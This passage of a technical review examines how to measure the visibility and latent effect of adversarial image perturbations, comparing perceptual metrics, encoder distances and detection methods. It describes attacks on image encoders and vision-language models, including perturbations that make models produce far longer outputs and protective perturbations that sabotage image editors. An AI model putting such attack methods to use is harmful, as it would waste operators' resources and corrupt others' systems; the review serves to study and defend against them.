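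Sample size limits what a negative result can show. If none of 20 viewers notices a change, the true detection rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that a change is imperceptible, a study has to set in advance the largest difference it would accept as negligible, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger. *SCOOTER* (2025) does this for unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel budget and only have to produce natural-looking pictures. Its benchmark has more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings and a margin of imperceptibility of ±0.2. Viewers easily distinguished authentic pictures from those modified by unrestricted attacks, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. The project's first proposal, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), had found that few of those papers tested the claim on people, and none with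 statistically significant results.

The finding applies to attacks that edit a picture through a diffusion model with no limit on pixel changes, for which the published PSNR is often below 25 decibels, but it does not apply directly to latent attacks with a small pixel budget.

### Attacks on the metrics themselves

LPIPS measures a latent shift in AlexNet or VGG instead of in the encoder under attack. It scales the feature vector at each position to length 1, and two vectors of that length have a squared difference of 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. Without channel weights, LPIPS is therefore exactly twice the cosine distance between two pictures' features, averaged over positions and summed over layers. An attacker can change these features in the same way as any others.

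Ghildyal and Liu tested whether small perturbations could reverse a metric's ranking of two pictures. They used the same kind of data that LPIPS was trained on, a reference with two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 cases in which all the viewers had chosen the same version. They then perturbed the version that the metric placed closer to the reference until the metric placed it further away than the other. If s₁ is the distance of the perturbed version from the reference and s₂ that of the other version, the attack maximises

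( s₂ / (s₁ + s₂) − 1 )²

The fraction starts near 1 when the metric clearly agrees with the viewers, and the metric's ranking reverses once the fraction falls below 0.5. For a one-step attack, Ghildyal and Liu raised the budget in tiny increments until the ranking reversed, and treated the perturbation as imperceptible if the final budget was small. In one example, PGD reversed the ranking with a root-mean-square change of 2.1/255, or a PSNR of 41.7 decibels.

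All the tested metrics were vulnerable, including older ones that use no neural network. Some attacks needed no access to the metric. Perturbations that moved pixels slightly to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics, and adding a PGD step strengthened this transfer. Anyone who judges visibility by a single metric should therefore check whether the attack optimised that metric or a similar one. LPA, for example, has a low LPIPS because its objective penalises LPIPS.

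Ghazanfari and colleagues built R-LPIPS because LPIPS can assign a large distance to pictures that people find alike. They kept AlexNet fixed and refitted the channel weights on pairs of distorted images, perturbing one image in each pair adversarially at every training step. For distortions made by neural networks, LPIPS matched people's choice of which distorted image was closer to the original 83.5 per cent of the time. Attacks at 8/255 on one of the two images lowered this to between 68 and 70 per cent, while R-LPIPS fell from 83.0 to about 75 per cent. On traditional distortions, such as blur and compression, R-LPIPS was less accurate than LPIPS even before any attack, matching people's choices 70.9 per cent of the time compared with 74.6.

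Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran an untargeted latent attack on the LPIPS network, maximising the squared difference in features within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Nearly all the attacked ImageNet pictures had an LPIPS above 0.5, while their R-LPIPS was far lower. They conclude that LPIPS exaggerates a nearly imperceptible change.

The human studies cast doubt on that conclusion. A budget of 0.05 is 12.75 steps out of 255, and many viewers noticed perturbations of 8 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues used an LPIPS distance of 0.5, computed with a different formula, as a limit for attacks and not as a threshold of visibility, but Ghazanfari and colleagues cite them for the idea that people can see a difference above 0.5. R-LPIPS may assign small distances to changes that many people would see.

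The same doubt applies to their attacks on classifiers. When they used R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit LPA, again with a limit of 0.5, a defended classifier's accuracy fell from 9.8 to 0.2 per cent. R-LPIPS gives smaller values for the same change, so this limit probably allows larger changes, and the two attacks may not be equally visible.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) makes the whole encoder robust instead of only the channel weights. It starts with a CLIP encoder trained further on attacked images, without labels. Distances between this encoder's features predicted human judgements better than existing metrics did, even without being fitted to those judgements. After fitting, they matched the best metrics and remained robust. The paper also used the metric to find sexual or otherwise unsafe images by their similarity to others.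 A small perturbation completely degraded detection with standard perceptual metrics, while the robust metric stayed accurate. These results suggest that training an encoder to resist latent attacks also brings its distances closer to human perception.

### A distance built from an encoder's sensitivity

The Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD), which Saini and colleagues published in October 2026, uses an encoder's Jacobian to decide which feature changes should count. The encoder is a small DINOv2, which cuts a picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. After its first block of layers, each patch has a vector h of 384 numbers. With J as the Jacobian of the encoder's final output z with respect to h, Saini and colleagues averaged JᵀJ over the patches of 100 unlabelled pictures and kept the 64 directions to which the output responds most. These directions form a matrix U, the lens. The distance is

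JLD(x, y) = √[ (1/N) Σₜ ‖Uᵀ(hₜ(x) − hₜ(y))‖² ] + ½ [1 − cos(z(x), z(y))]

where t runs over the N patches. Before the comparison, a filter blurs the colours of both pictures but not their brightness, because people see fine detail less well in colour.

Saini and colleagues compared JLD with other metrics on databases of distorted pictures that people had rated. The table shows each metric's average rank correlation with the ratings on four standard databases and its correlation on PIPAL, which contains the output of restoration software and image generators. It also shows the share of human preferences each metric predicted when two pictures had nearly equal PSNR.

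| Metric | Four databases | PIPAL | Preferences at equal PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.760 | 0.255 | 48.7% |
| SSIM | 0.749 | 0.363 | – |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.802 | 0.612 | 65.3% |
| DISTS | 0.900 | 0.704 | 74.4% |
| JLD | 0.926 | 0.624 | 76.0% |

Most of JLD's advantage comes from the choice of directions. Comparing all 384 numbers without the lens gave an average of 0.772 on the four databases, as did using 64 random directions. The lens alone gave 0.905. The lens was fitted without human ratings, but Saini and colleagues used ratings from two of the databases to choose among 245 settings. In their own small study, ten people judged 40 cases where metrics disagreed. The lens matched the majority in 24 of 28 decided cases, and DISTS matched it in 14 of 26. On PIPAL, JLD was well behind DISTS and further behind DreamSim, a metric fitted to human choices, which scored 0.759.

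For ordinary damage such as compression, blur and noise, the changes that most affect DINOv2's output are thus roughly the ones people find most severe. But an attacker could use changes that JLD misses. The lens keeps 64 numbers for each patch of 588 colour values, so small changes to a picture have no effect on the lens term in at least 89 per cent of the possible directions.

### Colour changes

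Metric scores often differ from viewers' ratings when colours change. In one pair from the JLD study, a compressed picture and a colour-shifted one had almost the same PSNR, 25.18 and 25.16 decibels. On a scale from 1 to 5, viewers rated the compressed picture 3.67 and the colour-shifted one 1.47, but LPIPS and DISTS both ranked the colour-shifted picture as closer to the original.

Conversely, fine colour noise can bother viewers far less than its PSNR would suggest. At a PSNR of about 21 decibels, viewers rated a picture with colour noise 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 9, but a compressed version of the same picture only 1.66.

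An attacker who works in Lab space can use both effects by holding L fixed and changing only a and b. People tend to average out changes that alternate from pixel to pixel, though CIEDE2000 counts every one. They easily see a broad tint, but LPIPS may still be low. At the medium and large budgets, viewers noticed ReColorAdv, which alters colours across the picture, more often than any other attack Laidlaw and colleagues tested. A test of a colour attack should therefore include viewers, or at least a metric that handles fine and broad colour changes differently.

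### Invisible changes and the attacked encoder

A perceptual metric that agreed perfectly with viewers would still not measure the attacked encoder's latent shift. For example, Saini and colleagues perturbed each of eight pictures three times at a nominal PSNR of 40 decibels, once with random noise, once to maximise the lens distance and once to leave that distance nearly unchanged.

The perturbation that maximised the lens distance made it 134 times as large as random noise did, but raised LPIPS by a factor of only 1.23. The perturbation designed to leave the lens distance nearly unchanged raised LPIPS by a factor of 14.5. Only tests with human viewers could show which metric better reflects visibility. But the lens distance also measures how far DINOv2's early features move along the directions that most affect its output, and the first perturbation moved them much further than noise did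 with little extra change in LPIPS. A low LPIPS, or a panel of viewers who notice nothing, therefore does not rule out a large shift in the attacked encoder's features.

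## Measures of latent shift

Measures of latent shift show how far an attack moved an image's representation by comparing the encoder's output for the original image, z = E(x), with its output for the attacked image, zₐ = E(x + δ). Several formulas reduce this pair to one number, and they can rank the same two attacks differently. Attackers also use most of these formulas as objectives.

### Euclidean distance

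The most direct measure is the straight-line distance between the two outputs:

‖zₐ − z‖₂ = √[ Σⱼ (zₐⱼ − zⱼ)² ]

The Euclidean distance between an encoder's outputs for the clean and attacked images depends on the number of outputs and on their scale, which is arbitrary. If an attack moves every output by 0.1, the distance is 2.8 for a pooled vector of 768 numbers, 6.4 for the 4,096 numbers of the SD-VAE, and 44 for the 196,608 patch values of the base-size DINOv2. Raw distances from different encoders therefore can't be compared.

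The relative distance, ‖zₐ − z‖₂ / ‖z‖₂, divides the distance by the length of the original vector, so it stays the same if an engineer multiplies every output by ten. But adding a constant to an output can change it. Suppose an encoder has two outputs, with z = (1, 0) and zₐ = (0, 1), so the relative distance is 1.41. If the engineer adds 10 to the first output for every picture and subtracts it again before the head, the application behaves as before, but the vectors become (11, 0) and (10, 1) and the relative distance falls to 0.13.

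Both versions also weight every output equally, whether or not a head uses it. An output that varies widely among ordinary pictures can dominate the sum. Dividing the change in each output by that output's standard deviation over a set of ordinary pictures corrects for this, but doesn't show whether the change affects a head's result.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors. It suits a search engine that scales every vector to length 1 before comparing them, but not a head whose output depends on the vector's length.

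A cosine close to 1 can also make two vectors seem closer than they are. For two vectors of equal length, the relative distance is √(2(1 − cos)). A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees and a relative distance of 0.24, so the representation has moved by about a quarter of its length. Small shifts look smaller still because halving a small angle divides 1 − cos by about four.

Like the relative distance, the cosine depends on where zero is. In the example with two outputs, adding 10 to the first output raises the cosine from 0 to 0.995. If an encoder's vectors all share a large common component, even unrelated pictures will have a high cosine. In Chung and Kim's test with simple shapes, the cosine was often above 0.97 even for pictures with the wrong arrangement. A cosine of 0.97 after an attack could therefore mean that the attack had almost no effect, or that the encoder now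 gives the picture a vector like that of a different picture.

Subtracting the average embedding of a large set of images from each embedding before taking the cosine removes the component that the embeddings have in common. The score then depends on which images were averaged, so researchers should report the set along with the score.

### Distances between VAE posteriors

Because a VAE draws its latent vector at random, comparing samples adds noise to the measurement. With 4,096 coordinates and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, two samples for the same unattacked picture are typically about 9 apart. Comparing the means avoids this noise. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* derives its untargeted attack from the squared shift of the means, ‖μₐ − μ‖². This measure ignores changes in the standard deviations.

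The KL divergence includes both. When the two posteriors have the same standard deviations, most of the terms in its formula cancel, leaving

KL = Σⱼ (μₐⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²)

If σ is the same for every coordinate, this is the squared shift of the means divided by twice the variance. The same shift can therefore have very different scores. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which does not divide by the variance, stays the same:

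| Shift of the means | Standard deviation | KL | 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1 |

This behaviour can be useful because KL measures the shift in units of the noise added during training. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the two posteriors overlap heavily, and many samples could have come from either. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the means are ten standard deviations apart and the overlap is negligible. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* argues that the noise forces nearby latent vectors to represent similar pictures. If so, a shift well within the noise should have little effect on the reconstruction. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten also leaves KL unchanged but increases the Wasserstein distance tenfold. But if a head uses only the means, the noise is irrelevant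 to it, and a KL of 5,000 may describe the same change in its input as a KL of 0.5.

KL can change greatly depending on the order of the two distributions. Suppose an attack narrows the standard deviation of one coordinate from 1 to 0.1 without changing its mean. KL is 1.8 from the attacked posterior to the clean one and 47.2 in the other direction. Symmetric KL, the average of the two, is 24.5, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.9. A head that uses only the mean receives the same input before and after the attack.

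The experiments in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* show how this can affect a conclusion about robustness. On pictures of clothing, the symmetric KL between the posteriors of attacked and original pictures fell as β rose, which suggests a higher β makes the encoder more robust. But in targeted attacks, the reconstructions resembled the target more than the original even at high β. Wider posteriors could explain the mismatch. The average KL between a posterior and the standard Gaussian fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10. The posteriors of unrelated pictures probably moved closer together too, so a smaller KL after an attack doesn't necessarily mean the attack was less effective.

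The same scale effect can make an encoder look less robust when the measure is KL to the attacker's target, because a small value then counts as a success for the attacker. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* used this measure on VAEs trained with a penalty on dependence between latent coordinates. Attacks ended further from their targets as the penalty grew, but in many cases the trend reversed at the highest settings. The paper links the reversal to weaker pressure for accurate reconstructions. Wider posteriors would also lower the KL, even if the attacks had not improved.

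KL is summed over coordinates, so its total depends on which ones a researcher includes. This matters for NVAE, whose latent variables form many levels. For targeted attacks on NVAE, *Diagnosing Vulnerability* reports a symmetric KL of 270 when only the top level is attacked and 803 when the top eight are. The attack with the larger KL did less damage, with an MS-SSIM of 0.46 between the original and attacked reconstructions, compared with 0.25 for the top-level attack. If each total covers only the attacked levels, the second has more terms. If both cover the same levels, the attack that moved the posterior further changed the reconstruction less. Either way, the totals do not rank the attacks by their effect on the reconstruction.

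### Patch-by-patch shifts

When an encoder outputs a grid of vectors, a single distance over the whole grid doesn't show where the change occurred. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* computes a cosine distance for each patch and summarises the results by their mean and their 99th percentile, which only 1 per cent of patches exceed. If an attack rotates 20 of the 1,369 vectors in DINOv2's grid by 90 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean is 0.015 but the 99th percentile is 1. If every patch instead shifts by 0.015, both are 0.015. An attack on a small object can therefore barely raise the mean, and the 99th percentile doesn't measure how far most patches shift.

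This June 2026 study measured the mean shift in five encoders (two CLIP models, SigLIP, EVA-02 and DINOv2). The perturbations were optimised against CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-02, which was trained partly to predict a CLIP-type model's features for hidden parts of images. They could change a colour value by up to 25.5 steps out of 255, within a separate visibility limit. DINOv2 had the largest mean shift, about three times that of the smaller CLIP model, although the attack had not targeted it.

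The ranking doesn't establish that DINOv2 is the least robust of the five encoders. The perturbations may have transferred unusually well to it, or its patch vectors may turn further than the other encoders' under any change, including harmless ones. Measuring the effect of harmless changes on all five encoders would distinguish these explanations, but the study reports those measurements only for DINOv2.

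The attack moved different patches in different photographs. The study correlated the maps of patch shifts between photographs, and the average correlation for each encoder was between −0.03 and 0.12. The content of the photograph largely determined which patches moved, so a map from one photograph is of little use for predicting the map for another.

Patch shifts are also large when image content moves, because they compare the vectors at the same position in both grids. Using a threshold of 0.224 on the 99th percentile of patch shifts, the study separated all 100 attacked photographs from copies that had been lightly compressed or slightly resized. The test failed on cropped copies. Keeping the central 80 per cent of a photograph and enlarging it to full size gave an average 99th percentile of 0.86, higher than the median of 0.80 for outputs of the image generator gpt-image-1, which had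 redrawn the whole picture.

An error in the same project illustrates the problem. The Gemini image generator made 15 outputs from one sideways photograph and turned the picture upright in four of them, but the measurement still used the sideways version as its reference. These four had a mean patch shift of about 0.71, and in an early draft the author mistook them for a distinct kind of output with inverted brightness. The author discovered the error only by looking at the pictures, and withdrew the result.

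### Neighbours, ranks and tokens

Comparing nearest neighbours avoids the problem of units. A researcher chooses a gallery of other pictures, finds the k nearest to z and the k nearest to zₐ, and reports the share that appear in both lists:

overlap = |Nₖ(z) ∩ Nₖ(zₐ)| / k

Alternatively, the researcher adds the original image to the gallery, searches it with the attacked image, and records the original's rank. Multiplying all the encoder's outputs by ten changes neither score.

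Both depend on the gallery instead. Suppose an encoder has one output, the original is at 0, and the gallery contains pictures at 1 and −1.1. A shift of −0.06 is enough to change the nearest neighbour. If the second picture is at −9, even a shift of −3.9 does not change it. If the nearest and second-nearest pictures are at distances a and b from z, no shift shorter than (b − a)/2 can change which is nearest. The same shift can therefore look serious in a crowded gallery and go unnoticed in a sparse one. For example, an attacked picture's original might rank first in a gallery of 100 but thousands of places lower in a gallery of a million.

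For a discrete tokenizer with N positions, the corresponding score is the share of tokens that change:

changed share = (number of positions i where cₐᵢ ≠ cᵢ) / N

Here cᵢ and cₐᵢ are the tokens for the original and the attacked picture. The score counts every changed token equally, however different the old and new tokens are. In Loughzali and colleagues' tests, random noise changed most of the tokens but had almost no effect on a medical model's answers. A researcher can also report the average distance between the old and new codebook entries, to which replacing an entry with a nearly identical one adds almost nothing. But this average has the units of the codebook, so it can't be compared across tokenizers either.

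### Two reference distances

A latent distance becomes easier to interpret next to two others from the same encoder. One is the distance h between a picture and harmless variants of it, such as a re-encoded file or a slightly cropped copy. The other is the distance u between different pictures. The attack's position between them is

r = (d(zₐ, z) − h) / (u − h)

where d is the chosen measure and h and u are averages. If r is 0, the attack moved the representation as far as a harmless edit does, and if r is 1, as far as replacing the picture with another. For Euclidean distance, any rescaling of the outputs cancels.

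Suppose an attacked picture has a cosine of 0.97 to the original in two encoders, and re-encoded copies have a cosine of 0.99 in both. If the average cosine between different pictures is 0.2 in the first encoder, then r = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.025. If it is 0.9 in the second, then r = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ 0.22. Relative to each encoder's range, the shift is about nine times as large in the second.

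The value of r also depends on the measure. If h is negligible, a shift half as long as the distance to a different picture gives an r of about 0.5 by Euclidean distance and 0.25 by KL with equal variances, which scales with the square of the distance. Values of r are therefore comparable only when they come from the same measure.

*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* reports how far harmless image changes move DINOv2's pooled vector, measured on 25 photographs. The last row is for pictures that gpt-image-1 redrew when told to reproduce them exactly.

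| Change to the photograph | Cosine distance, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 85 | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| Shrunk to 94% and enlarged again | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 0.010 ± 0.005 |
| Shrunk to 50% and enlarged again | 0.011 ± 0.009 |
| Central 80% cropped and enlarged | 0.042 ± 0.023 |
| Redrawn by gpt-image-1 | 0.135 ± 0.069 |

Cropping moved the pooled vector 14 times as far as light compression did. An attack with a cosine distance of 0.03 would therefore look severe compared with compression but unremarkable compared with cropping. The right comparison depends on which image changes the application must tolerate. A search engine for photographs should tolerate crops, but a system that receives only re-encoded copies of registered files doesn't need to.

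Averages also don't show whether the harmless variants and the redrawn pictures overlap. The study reports that none of the 125 harmless variants scored above 0.047, the lowest score of any redrawn picture. The table contradicts this, because 25 crops with a mean of 0.042 can't have a standard deviation of 0.023 if all of them are below 0.047. The reported AUROC of 0.989 for separating the two groups also implies some overlap, since perfect separation would give 1. An upper percentile of the harmless distances would be a safer reference than their mean.

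The reference distance between different pictures must also suit the task. For an attack on a face-recognition system, the useful references are the distances between photographs of the same person and between photographs of different people, because the attack only has to move the embedding of one face as far as that of another. Two random photographs, such as one of a beach and one of a train, may be further apart than two faces.

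The shape of the data sometimes gives a rough estimate of u. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* found that CLIP embeddings lie on a thin shell, at nearly the same distance R from their average. Two embeddings in unrelated directions from that average are about 1.4R apart. Embeddings of pictures with similar subjects would be closer.

### Detecting attacks from CLIP embeddings

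All these measures need the original picture, which a system that receives an upload usually doesn't have. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, from June 2026, tests whether the attacked picture's embedding is enough to detect an attack. The perturbations came from attacks on four classifiers other than CLIP, but they still measurably lowered the cosine similarity between clean and attacked CLIP embeddings. As the perturbation budget grew, the average attacked embedding moved steadily away from the average clean one.

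A simple detector scores each picture by the distance between its embedding and the point towards which attacked embeddings drift. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, its AUROC was 0.94 for the one-step attack FGSM and 0.89 for PGD. It was only 0.66 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.67 for DeepFool, two attacks designed to change the label with a very small perturbation. Those attacks may have moved the embedding less, or in another direction.

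The paper's main detector compares the picture with text instead. It uses ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between each caption and each of 200 clean pictures.
2. Standardise the scores for each caption to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Find the first principal component, the direction in which the clean pictures' ten scores vary most.
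4. Score a new picture by projecting its ten standardised cosines onto that direction.

The score thus measures how similar a picture is to descriptions of damage, not how far it has shifted from an original. This detector had the best average result among the methods compared on three of the four classifiers, and the second best on the fourth. But the clean pictures alone determine the direction in step 3, so attacked pictures may not differ from them along it. The detector is also sensitive to how the captions are worded. One caption separated clean from attacked pictures poorly, although it meant nearly the same as two of the successful ones.

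### High CLIP similarity after a successful attack

An attack can have a large effect while the CLIP cosine stays high. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make vision-language models write much longer outputs, which use more of the operator's time and energy. The paper's own attack also rewrites the user's question, so the earlier Verbose Images attack, which changes only the picture, is a cleaner test of CLIP cosine.

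With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Verbose Images made the outputs of five models between 2.3 and 33 times as long on two sets of photographs. Random noise barely changed output length. The CLIP cosine between original and attacked images averaged 0.97, with a range of 0.94 to 0.97 across models and datasets. A small shift on one measure therefore does not prove that an image is safe.

The measurements by Ni and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that such attacks need no substantial change in the representation. They give no cosine for noise or unrelated pictures for comparison, and a cosine of 0.97 can correspond to a relative distance of 0.24. Most of these models also use encoders other than CLIP. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL has its own, so the representations in those encoders could have changed much more than CLIP's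 did. The language model also receives information derived from the patch vectors, which can change more than a pooled embedding does.

The cosine did not rank the attacks by their effect either. These are the results for BLIP-2 on one set of photographs, with two other attacks that change only the picture, NICGSlowDown and Hidden Tail:

| Attack | CLIP cosine to the original | Words in the output | Time (seconds) |
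|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Hidden Tail | 0.958 | 52 | 2.3 |
| NICGSlowDown | 0.973 | 87 | 4.5 |
| Verbose Images | 0.971 | 212 | 12.1 |

Hidden Tail moved the CLIP embedding furthest but had the smallest effect. NICGSlowDown and Verbose Images had almost the same cosine, but Verbose Images produced more than twice as many words and took nearly three times as long.

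## Effects on reconstructions and on tasks that use the encoder

Researchers can also judge a latent shift by its effect on downstream outputs, such as reconstructions, edits, labels or captions. This avoids the arbitrary units of latent distances, but it measures the encoder and the rest of the system together.

### Comparing inputs and reconstructions

*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* measures the MS-SSIM between the original and attacked pictures, which should be high for a successful attack, and between their reconstructions, which should be low. For targeted attacks, it also compares the reconstructions of the attacked picture and the target. A high MS-SSIM between these means that the attack moved the output towards the target. Comparing reconstructions with each other, instead of with the original picture, keeps most of the autoencoder's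 ordinary loss of detail out of the score.

The 2021 experiment used an NVAE trained on photographs of celebrities. The attacker matched the target on the top one, two, four or eight levels of latent variables. Each row of the table averages 45 attacks, made from 15 originals and 3 targets.

| Levels attacked | Original and attacked input | Their reconstructions | Reconstructions of target and attacked input |
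|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

When the attacker matched up to four levels, the attacked face's reconstruction was closer to the target's than to the original's and took on features such as the target's head position, hairstyle and smile. With eight levels, it was slightly closer to the original's, so the attack had changed the output without really reaching the target. The first column does not show this difference.

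Comparing the reconstructions of unrelated faces would make these values easier to interpret. Portraits with similar framing share some structure, so reconstructions of two different people may already score well above zero.

*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) reports only the MS-SSIM between the original and attacked reconstructions. It omits the MS-SSIM between the original and attacked inputs on the grounds that this is the same for every model at a given perturbation size. That is only approximately true, because fixing the perturbation's L2 norm fixes PSNR but not MS-SSIM.

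### Distortion curves

A single attack shows what one perturbation size can achieve. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues constructed their curve, which covers many sizes, as follows for each pair of original and target pictures:

1. Run the attack with 51 different weights. VAEs are random, so average 128 attempts for each weight.
2. For each weight, plot the length of the perturbation on the horizontal axis and the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the target on the vertical axis.
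3. Rescale the horizontal axis so that 0 is no perturbation and 1 is the distance between the original and the target.
4. Rescale the vertical axis so that 1 is the distance from the target to the original's reconstruction, and 0 is the distance from the target to its own reconstruction, which is about the best the model can do.
5. Join the points and compute the area under the curve. A larger area means a more resistant model.

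Suppose the original and target images are 10 apart. The original's reconstruction is 9 from the target, and the target's reconstruction is 3 from the target. A perturbation of length 2 that brings the reconstruction to 6 from the target gives the point (0.2, 0.5), because 2 is a fifth of 10 and 6 is halfway between 9 and 3. A perturbation of length 5 that brings it to 3.6 gives (0.5, 0.1). The area under the line segments joining (0, 1), these two points and (1, 0) is 0.265.

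Suppose a second model's curve runs through (0, 1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0), then stays at zero. Its area is 0.26, almost the same as the first model's. The second model is more resistant at a perturbation of 0.2, but at 0.4 it has failed completely while the first has not. The ranking from a test at one perturbation size would therefore depend on the size chosen. The area doesn't show this difference either, so researchers should publish the curve along with the area. For imperceptible attacks, the far left of the curve matters most, since a perturbation half as long as the distance between two pictures is usually obvious.

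The areas below are multiplied by 100 and averaged over three image datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. DRAW is a VAE that builds its output in steps, with an attention mechanism that lets it work on one part of the image at a time. The latent attack used the KL objective, while the output attack minimised the distance between the reconstruction and the target.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
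|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The vertical axis measures exactly what the output attack optimises, which should favour that attack. The latent attack still did better on the first four models, but it did far worse on the 16-step versions of DRAW.

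Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism make DRAW more resistant. The output attack results support this for attention but not for repeated steps, since without attention the area is 27 with 1 step and 26 with 16. So the large gain in resistance from more steps under the latent attack probably occurs because that attack is weak.

A simple blend of the two pictures is a useful reference. Moving the original a fraction t of the way to the target gives a perturbation of t on the rescaled axis. If the autoencoder reproduces the blend faithfully, its output is at about 1 − t, so the curve is a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5. A latent attack that scores 95 therefore probably did much worse than blending would, unless DRAW reconstructs blends badly.

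In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found that every attack they inspected either visibly distorted the input or failed to reproduce the target well. Later targeted attacks changed the input much less, as the results for NVAE show, but their reconstructions still did not match the target exactly.

### High scores for inputs, low scores for outputs

A high PSNR or SSIM between the original and attacked inputs supports the claim that the change is hard to see, while a low score between the two outputs supports the claim that the attack had an effect. A PSNR of 35 decibels could therefore be evidence of success if it compares the inputs, or of failure if it compares the outputs.

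Studies of tools that protect photographs from generative editing report both. These tools add a small perturbation to a photograph before its owner publishes it, so that an editing model produces a poor result. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, tested such tools on 500 pictures with two editors, InstructPix2Pix and one based on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). Their own method predicts the finished edit from an early stage of editing and pushes the prediction away from the edit that the clean picture would produce, so it attacks the editor as well as its encoder.

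Image editors start from random noise, so two edits of the same picture can differ even without a perturbation. Gu and colleagues therefore gave the clean and protected pictures the same instruction, random seed and settings. Any difference between the two edits then comes from the perturbation. They tested with seeds they hadn't used to compute the perturbation.

The table shows results for the SD3 editor at a budget of 8/255. PhotoGuard-E attacks the image encoder, AdvDM raises the error of the model's denoising network, and MIST combines two objectives. DCT-Shield perturbs the image's frequencies. The last column covers edits that two vision-language models both judged to have ignored the instruction or to be unusable.

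| Perturbation | PSNR of inputs (dB) | PSNR of edits (dB) | LPIPS of edits | Judged failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 20.8 | 0.28 | – |
| PhotoGuard-E | 31.7 | 19.0 | 0.33 | 58% |
| DCT-Shield | – | 17.3 | 0.42 | 70% |
| MIST | 33.2 | 14.1 | 0.53 | 56% |
| AdvDM | 33.7 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 84% |
| SPIN | 35.4 | 11.2 | 0.67 | 90% |

The random perturbation is an important control because identical inputs and seeds would give identical edits, while random changes within the same budget as the attacks already lower PSNR to 20.8 decibels. PhotoGuard-E, which attacks only the encoder, lowered it to 19.0, less than 2 decibels more. SPIN lowered PSNR by a further 9.6 decibels, or about nine times the squared error. On InstructPix2Pix, PhotoGuard-E did much better, lowering PSNR to 13.9 decibels, compared with 19.8 for the random perturbation.

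Output PSNR and judged failures also rank the methods differently. MIST's edits had about twice the squared error of DCT-Shield's, but the judges counted fewer failures among MIST's. An editor instructed to add snow, for example, might put it in different places on the protected and unprotected pictures, which would lower PSNR even though the edit succeeded. If an editor fails to recolour a small button as instructed, most pixels are still as they would have been, so PSNR stays high even though the edit failed.

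The two measures moved in opposite directions when Gu and colleagues switched to instructions that they hadn't used to compute the perturbation. MIST's edits became more like the clean ones, at 15.0 decibels, while its judged failures rose from 56 to 66 per cent. The failures may have risen because the new instructions were harder to follow. The failure rate for unprotected pictures would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

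Gu and colleagues also compared the final latent representations of the edits. SPIN produced an average cosine distance of 0.31 with SD3 and 0.76 with InstructPix2Pix, but the PSNR between the decoded edits was nearly the same, at 11.2 and 10.9 decibels. Latent distances from the two editors therefore cannot be compared directly as measures of damage.

### Identical inputs and different model weights

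*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) used a much smaller budget of 2/255 on 100 paintings. The protected pictures averaged 45.1 decibels, with an SSIM of 0.990 and an LPIPS of 0.010. Stable Diffusion 2.1 edited each clean and protected pair with the same prompt, settings and seed.

With the ordinary model, the two edits had an average LPIPS of 0.225 and an SSIM of 0.750. Kang and colleagues then retrained the model's autoencoder so that protected pictures came out as a high-contrast pattern and ordinary pictures came out normally. They also simulated someone removing this behaviour by training the encoder to treat protected pictures as clean ones.

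| Model | LPIPS of edits | SSIM of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| Retrained to react to protected pictures | 0.751 | 0.103 |
| The same model after 20 epochs of removal training | 0.118 | 0.903 |

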